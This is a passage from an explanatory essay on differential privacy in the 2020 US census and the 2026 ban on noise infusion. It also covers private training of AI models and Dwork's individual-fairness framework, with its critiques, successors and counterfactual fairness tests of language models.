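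These values are large. An ε of 17.14 allows an output's probability to change by a factor of about 28 million, so the formal guarantee is little reassurance by itself. The tighter accounting of Kulynych and colleagues adds some reassurance, as does a direct test. Abowd and colleagues processed the 2010 data with the 2020 system and repeated their attack with the better database. Its success rate on the vulnerable group fell from 95 to 22 per cent, about the same as proportional guessing. Swapping 5 per cent of homes left the rate at 97 per cent, and swapping half of them left it at 78 per cent. This is good evidence that the system protects against a realistic attack despite its high ε, but it covers only one attack, and people who had helped to build the system designed the test.

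The protection makes the data less accurate, mostly for small places. With ages grouped into bands, 76 per cent of the records rebuilt from the 2020 system's output matched a real person's answers in blocks of 1,000 people or more. In blocks of fewer than ten people, 8 per cent matched, compared with 74 per cent under the 2010 method. Much of the error cancels out across a district of many blocks, but it remains in the figures for a single hamlet.

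Critics expected the most damage in redistricting. In *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting* (2021), Christopher Kenny and colleagues examined a trial version with ε = 12.2. They found that it systematically undercounted racially or politically mixed precincts and would probably prevent states from drawing districts as equal in population as the courts require. They also found that analysts could still predict a voter's race accurately, which made the added error seem pointless.

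The Bureau reduced the noise by raising ε from 12.2 to 19.61 before it published the real tables. Abowd and colleagues cite two later studies in their defence. Wright and Irimata (2021) judged the published data fit for redistricting and voting-rights cases, and Christ and colleagues (2022) found the data about as useful as swapped data and better protected. On predicting race, Abowd and colleagues reply that Kenny's team mistook general patterns, like the one in Lincoln County, for leaks. This answers the complaint about privacy but not the one about undercounted precincts. The undercounts depend on how the Bureau adjusts the noisy counts as well as on ε.

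### What happens to published research

In October 2026, Ryan Steed, Alessandro Acquisti and Eduardo Abraham Schnadower Mustri reported a broader test of usefulness. According to MIT Sloan's *New research finds privacy protections preserve most social science findings*, they examined 303 findings from 93 published studies. About 91 per cent of the conclusions held under commonly used settings for differential privacy, and 77 per cent under much stronger privacy settings. The distortions were generally smaller than the variation seen in many replication studies.

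These results weaken the claim that noise makes data useless for research, but they provide much less evidence about small places and groups. A typical social science finding is about an average or a relationship across many people, so it can hold even if the figures for one village or one group of 200 people are badly wrong.

### The 2026 ban on noise

By then the Bureau could no longer use the method in new publications. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26) prohibited noise infusion in all statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must prefer coarsening (publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges) and may use suppression (withholding figures) only as a last resort.

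The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset and does not mention record swapping. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, confirmed that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau cannot simply return to its 2010 methods. The ban applies only to new publications. Outside researchers working with confidential records in the government's secure data centres may still use noise in their own reports.

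The case for the order is mostly about accuracy and trust. The order makes accurate and objective information a primary goal. The Bureau wrote in August that noise had led to concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. According to The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026), Bureau officials told an audience that month that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. Simon Kissane, a reader of Scott Aaronson's blog, gave the example of Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic village in New York where the 2020 tables show 17 Native Americans. Kissane doubted the figure but had no way to tell whether it came from noise, a mistake on a form or real residents. Aaronson conceded that differential privacy can produce absurd-looking counts and that its supporters should explain it better.

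The Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, complained that even if the census asked about citizenship, differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". This is an objection to the protection itself, since the Census Act forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies an individual's answers.

Dwork (2026) quoted that complaint in *An American privacy emergency* as evidence that the order served political interests. Her post appeared on Aaronson's blog on 2 July with six co-signers, including Abowd and Adam Smith, her co-author on the 2006 paper. They wrote that the order had bypassed legally required procedures and would make statistics less useful, weaken protection or do both. The order would end swapping, used in the census since 1990, and the noise that had protected quarterly workforce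 figures since 2002. It would also end differential privacy in the Bureau's commuting maps, which had used it since 2008.

Their main example extends one from the Economic Innovation Group's *A new threat to economic data*. In the original, a county with two breweries publishes its total number of brewery workers, so each owner can subtract their own staff to learn how many the other employs. Withholding the total prevents this but also leaves a prospective brewer with no information about the market.

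Dwork and her co-signers imagine a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Every published total covers at least two firms. Suppose the tables show 27 workers in South Bend's beer-related firms, 32 in the two breweries and 19 in the two publicly owned firms. The last two totals add up to 51, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting South Bend's 27 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 workers. The South Bend brewery therefore has 20 and its bottler 7. If the tables also show 17 workers in North Bend's beer-related firms, the bottler there has 5.

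The totals by town and by type of business would have been safe without the total for publicly owned firms, because many different sets of numbers would fit them. An agency could notice the problem in this county and withhold that total. But the Bureau publishes billions of figures, and each new table can be combined with all the earlier ones in the same way. The co-signers conclude that coarsening "can't be fixed". That claim is broader than their example supports, since sufficiently coarse statistics can be safe. They have a stronger case when they say that an agency limited to coarsening and suppression must give up a lot of detail to make its statistics safe.

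The argument about trust can also be answered. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* credits the 2020 system with allowing more detailed tables and with letting the Bureau describe the effect on data quality more openly than in earlier censuses. Kissane's difficulty with a single count remains, but users can at least estimate the likely error, which they couldn't do if the Bureau withheld how much noise it added.

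### The effects so far

In its August statement, the Bureau accepts that coarsening and suppression can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and groups. Officials conceded the same month that the rule would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

The first visible effect was a delay to estimates from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey and the only source of local estimates for most of its 40 or so topics. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) said it could not yet give a release date for the one-year estimates because it was assessing the order's impact. In September The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, blaming the order for the delay and asking his department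 to help resolve it. The Bureau later scheduled the estimates for 29 October, seven weeks later than the previous year's release on 11 September.

The survey's five-year estimates, which cover smaller places, have usually come out in December. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said that it was working towards releasing them in January 2027, and gave no reason for the timing. But it had scheduled the previous edition for 29 January 2026 before the order existed (*Tip Sheet Number 21*, 2025), so the January target is weak evidence of a further delay.

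The larger effects will take years to appear. Some noise will remain for now because certain states require it in their agreements to share unemployment insurance records. The Bureau plans to move the survey fully to permitted methods by 2029. It also plans to publish a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027, which should give the first good indication of how much block-level detail it can publish without noise. Abowd and colleagues had concluded that the available alternatives to the 2020 system would either fail to protect people or damage the redistricting data too much.

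### Training AI models

Differential privacy can also limit what an AI model retains from its training data. A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each training example, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of the changes that would reduce the model's error on that example. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google shortened any gradient longer than a fixed limit, summed the gradients and added Gaussian noise to the total before adjusting the model. The limit is the sensitivity, which sets the scale of the noise. The team also developed a way to calculate a tighter bound on the total privacy loss over thousands of adjustments. With ε = 8, their model recognised handwritten digits with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.3 per cent without privacy. On small colour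 photographs, a harder task, privacy reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points, to 73 per cent.

Language models lose more performance under differential privacy. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, with differential privacy from the start. The privacy guarantee, an ε of at most 2, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), not to each person. When Google prompted the model with the openings of passages from its training data, it found no detectable memorisation. Google judged the model's general ability to be about the same as that of models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

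## Fairness Through Awareness: the definition, the proofs and the objections

### Two simpler rules

A lender that keeps race out of its data can still discriminate by race, because other data reveal what it has left out. Dwork and colleagues therefore rejected this approach, "fairness through blindness". They cite an informal study of Facebook users that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own stated preference would not have hidden it.

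Blindness to group membership can also lead to bad choices. Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the reverse. A recruiter who knows only the majority's habits will look among the finance graduates and pick the less talented members of the minority. The "awareness" in the paper's title is a measure of similarity that can take such differences into account.

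The other simple rule is statistical parity, which requires groups to receive each outcome at equal rates. A company can satisfy this rule and still harm a minority group. It could interview the right number of minority candidates but deliberately choose unqualified ones, then cite their poor performance as a reason not to hire from that group. Dwork and colleagues call this the self-fulfilling prophecy. A careless company can cause the same harm by choosing its minority candidates at random.

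### Similar people, similar chances

Individual fairness starts from a similarity metric d, which gives every pair of people a distance for the decision at hand. The distance is near 0 for two applicants who are almost equally creditworthy and near 1 for two who are very different. A classifier M gives each person x a probability for every outcome, written M(x), and then draws the outcome at random. M is fair if, for every two people x and y,

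D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. When the only outcomes are a loan and a refusal, D is the difference between the two people's chances of a loan. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a chance of 0.8, the other's chance must lie between 0.7 and 0.9.

A bank that lends to everyone with a credit score of at least 620 breaks this rule. Applicants with scores of 619 and 620 are nearly alike, but their chances of a loan are 0 and 1. If each point of credit score counts as a distance of 0.01, the chance of a loan can rise by at most 0.01 per point, so at least 100 points must separate certain refusal from certain acceptance. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, mentions an objection by B. Johnson and Jordan that a rule of this kind would also forbid a minimum driving age. Few people would want a lottery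 to decide which 15-year-olds may drive, so the rule does not suit every decision. It also gives identical applicants only the same chance of a loan, so one may get it while the other does not.

Many classifiers satisfy the rule, including any that treats everyone identically. Two advertisers can use the same metric even if one wants customers with good credit and the other wants customers with poor credit. The firm states its preferences as a loss for each combination of person and outcome, and the best fair classifier is the one with the lowest average loss. Since the average loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, linear programming finds this classifier efficiently.

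Suppose a bank expects to gain $1,000 by lending to Ann, lose $200 by lending to Ben and lose $900 by lending to Carla. Ben is at distance 0.3 from both Ann and Carla, who are at distance 0.6 from each other. Without the rule, the bank would lend only to Ann and expect to make $1,000. Under the rule, guaranteeing Ann a loan would require giving Ben at least a 0.7 chance of one and Carla at least a 0.4 chance, which would reduce the expected profit to $500 at most. The linear program does slightly better by giving Ann a 0.6 chance, Ben a 0.3 chance and Carla none, for an expected profit of $540, a little over half of what the bank would expect without the rule.

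### When the rule also equalises groups

The rule does not mention race or sex, but it can still produce statistical parity. Whether it does depends on the earthmover distance between two groups, which is the smallest average shift that turns one group into the other. Suppose the distance between two people is the difference between their scores, and one group has scores of 0.2 and 0.6 while the other has 0.4 and 0.8. Shifting 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 moves each person by 0.2. Shifting 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 moves them by an average of 0.4, so the earthmover distance is 0.2.

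Dwork and colleagues proved that the groups' acceptance rates under any fair classifier can differ by at most this distance. Each person in the example has a counterpart in the other group 0.2 away, so their chances of acceptance differ by at most 0.2, and so do the group averages. Some fair classifier reaches this bound as long as no two people are more than 1 apart. In the example, accepting each person with a probability equal to their score does so, giving acceptance rates of 0.4 and 0.6.

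The rule therefore gives little protection to a group that is far from the rest of the population. In the paper's example, a minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, and 90 per cent of the minority have low credit scores, compared with 10 per cent of the majority. A lender shows low scorers a loan with worse terms, which seems reasonable, but a hostile lender could show them an insulting message instead and drive them away without breaking the rule. Adding statistical parity to the rule would prevent this, but if the whole minority had low scores, almost everyone would have to receive the same treatment.

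For such cases, "Fairness Through Awareness" proposes "fair affirmative action", which requires parity. It still requires similar people within each group to be treated similarly, but relaxes this rule between groups. The method first gives each member of the minority a probability of being matched with each member of the majority. Overall, the matches must be spread evenly across the majority, similar members of the minority must have similar probabilities, and the average distance between matched people must be as small as possible. A linear program then finds a fair classifier for the majority, with the firm's losses adjusted to include the minority. Each member of the minority is matched at random using these probabilities and treated the same way as their match.

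In the example with four scores, the two people in the lower group are 0.4 apart, so their lotteries can differ by at most 0.4. The person who scored 0.2 is treated like the person who scored 0.4 with probability 0.7, and like the person who scored 0.8 with probability 0.3. For the person who scored 0.6, these probabilities are reversed. If the upper group's chances of a loan are 0.4 and 0.8, the lower group's become 0.52 and 0.68, and both groups average 0.6. But the person who scored 0.6 in the lower group now has a chance 0.28 higher than the person who scored 0.4 in the upper group, which is a breach because their scores are only 0.2 apart. Dwork and colleagues proved that such breaches are, on average, no larger than the average distance between people and their counterparts.

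### Databases in place of people

Differential privacy is a special case of the same condition, with databases in place of people. The distance between two databases is ε times the number of records in which they differ, and D is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same output under the two databases. Neighbouring databases differ in one record, so the condition requires this logarithm to be at most ε. The ratio is therefore at most e^ε, as in the 2006 definition.

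Some results from differential privacy apply directly to fairness. A firm that receives a category for each person cannot widen the gap between two people's chances by anything it then does with that category. The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar designed for privacy, also gives a fair classifier without a linear program. It assigns each person to another person's position with a probability that falls exponentially with the distance between them. The average loss stays small if the number of people within a given distance does not grow too quickly as that distance increases.

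An important part of differential privacy, its ready-made metric, does not carry over to fairness. The distance between two databases is the number of records that differ, but no similar count gives the distance between two loan applicants.

### The missing metric

Dwork and colleagues wrote that justifying the assumption that a metric is available was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose a metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They pointed out that lenders and colleges already use rough metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results.

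The Census Bureau was using differential privacy in its commuting maps within two years of its definition. By contrast, seven years after the fairness paper, Ilvento wrote in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) that the need for a metric "has prevented its use in practice". Binns wrote in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that this difficulty had "arguably stymied" practical application.

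Ilvento proposed learning the metric by asking a limited number of questions to a human arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts can hardly judge how similar two people are but can more easily say who is equally deserving, so it asks only for the second kind of judgement. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), several judges look at pairs of people and say whether one should be treated at least as well as the other. The algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier that keeps violations of these judgements below a chosen limit, with each violation weighted by the share of judges who made that judgement.

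Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, used data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to study judgements about which pairs are similar and how large a difference in score is acceptable. Shah also calculated how much scores must change if the standard is left unsettled. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One possible standard requires the first two to be within 1/6 of each other, and the last two as well. Another requires this only of the middle two. Either standard can be met without changing anyone's score by more than 1/12. Meeting both requires changes of up to 1/4, because the highest and lowest scores can then be at most 1/2 apart. With n people, satisfying every candidate standard can require changes up to n − 1 times as large as satisfying the most demanding one alone. Modest uncertainty about who counts as similar can therefore force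 large changes in scores.

Human judges also have prejudices. Fleisher points out that averaging many judgements cancels random errors but not the biases that most judges share. Comparing outcomes between groups can help catch such biases, which is one reason Fleisher wants the two kinds of measure used together.

Fleisher's more fundamental objection is that the metric already contains the moral judgement that the rule was supposed to supply. One university treats race as relevant because racism makes its black students less likely to succeed there. Another adds points to black applicants' test scores to offset bias in the test and less access to preparation. Each can satisfy the rule with a suitable metric. Defenders can reply that the rule still helps people apply their moral judgements consistently. Fleisher finds this reply promising, but it makes the rule a tool rather than a definition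 of fairness. The 2012 paper largely anticipated the objection, since it described the metric as society's best approximation to the truth and allowed for this kind of adjustment to test scores.

Treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. A college that rejects everybody obeys the rule, though no college would want to do that. Fleisher also imagines a tool that raises every defendant's risk score by the same amount without justification. That mistake is much easier to make, and it would not break the rule either.

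Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and scores 20 points higher, and the committee still cannot decide. If indecision means that the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, Bridget's distance must equal Claire's both before and after the retake. But the higher score moved Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances fits. This argument seems weaker than the others because the rule only needs a limit on how differently the committee may treat Bridget and Claire, and the committee could set that limit without ranking them.

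### Rules that do without a metric

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, later helped develop a rule that uses actual outcomes instead of a metric. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equal opportunity, which in lending means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal chances across groups for people who would default. Unlike statistical parity, both allow a perfectly accurate classifier even when repayment rates differ between groups.

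They tested these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting on any account. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, black people found it much harder to qualify than white people. Equal opportunity kept 92.8 per cent, equalized odds 80.2 per cent and statistical parity 69.8 per cent. Equalized odds lowers profit because the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one whose defaults are hardest to predict.

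Equal opportunity is much easier to check than individual fairness, but Hardt and colleagues proved that such checks have a limit. They constructed two lenders, one that uses race itself to predict repayment and another that uses only income, which is correlated with race. The scores, outcomes and races have exactly the same statistics for both, so no test based on those statistics can distinguish the lenders. Distinguishing them requires a judgement about which features a lender may use, and a similarity metric would have to include that judgement.

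Binns argues that the conflict researchers often see between individual and group fairness comes from unstated assumptions about why groups differ. If a college believes that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by 100 points, it can equalise the groups' admission rates or treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. Both policies reflect the same belief. The earthmover theorem supports Binns, because adding the points usually brings the groups' scores closer together, and the 2012 rule then allows less difference between their admission rates. Eva, in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, also finds the rule closely related to a criterion for group fairness.

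Dwork's later work tries to protect people within groups without needing a full metric. According to *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023), one way to bridge individual and group fairness is to enforce a group rule for a very large collection of overlapping groups at once. The best-known version is multicalibration, which Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum, Dwork's former colleagues at Microsoft, introduced with Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and Michael Kim. For example, in each of these groups, about 70 per cent of the people given a 70 per cent forecast should have the predicted outcome. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) applies a similar idea to the similarity metric itself. Its method needs the metric only for a random sample of pairs, but it guarantees fair treatment only across groups that a simple computation can identify.

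In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what makes an individual forecast right when each patient either survives five years or does not. They imagine a medical board that receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or drawn at random from a program's forecasts. The program passes if the board cannot tell which. The test has four levels. At the first, the board sees only the files and outcomes, and at the second it also sees each patient's forecast. At the third it may query the program about any patient, and at the fourth it may read the program's code.

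Dwork and colleagues proved that the second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, and that a program can pass it without being much more complex than the board's tests. Under plausible assumptions, passing the third and fourth levels can require a far more complex program. Querying a program is therefore a much stronger test than examining its past forecasts. They use this result to argue that courts using risk scores should let auditors query the algorithm.

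This standard applies to forecasts, not to the treatment of people. If racism lowers black students' graduation rates, an accurate forecast will reflect that, and a college that uses the forecast to admit students will pass the harm on. A similarity metric can correct for it if someone is willing to make the judgement. The mathematics also has uses outside fairness. Dwork (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, connects it to the theory of objects that only look random. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) examines its role in building a single predictor that can serve many goals.

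### Language models

Tests of language models often use a simple case of individual fairness that needs no metric: two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute should produce the same output. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this counterfactual fairness and classes it as an individual notion. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) applied such a test to 18 models that assess call-centre workers from transcripts. The models reversed their judgements in 5.41 to 12.95 per cent of cases. Accuracy was a poor guide to fairness. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini had similar accuracy, at 81 and 79 per cent, but reversal rates of 6.3 and 10.9 per cent.

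Identical treatment is the wrong goal when a difference between groups matters, as it can in medical advice for men and women. Fleisher had criticised an earlier method on similar grounds. That method required the same result whenever only a protected attribute changed, so it could never count affirmative action as fair. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models assumed identical treatment, and introduced tests of whether models recognise relevant differences. These tests have the same problem as the metric, because they also depend on somebody's judgement about which differences are relevant.

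Models have done badly on such tests, but the reason is uncertain. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they may have the ability but fall back on a simpler idea of fairness, that all groups should be treated the same. The scores also depend on how the questions are asked. Across 22 prompt variations in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored between 0.32 and 0.42 out of 1 on one category of questions and between 0.44 and 0.55 on another.
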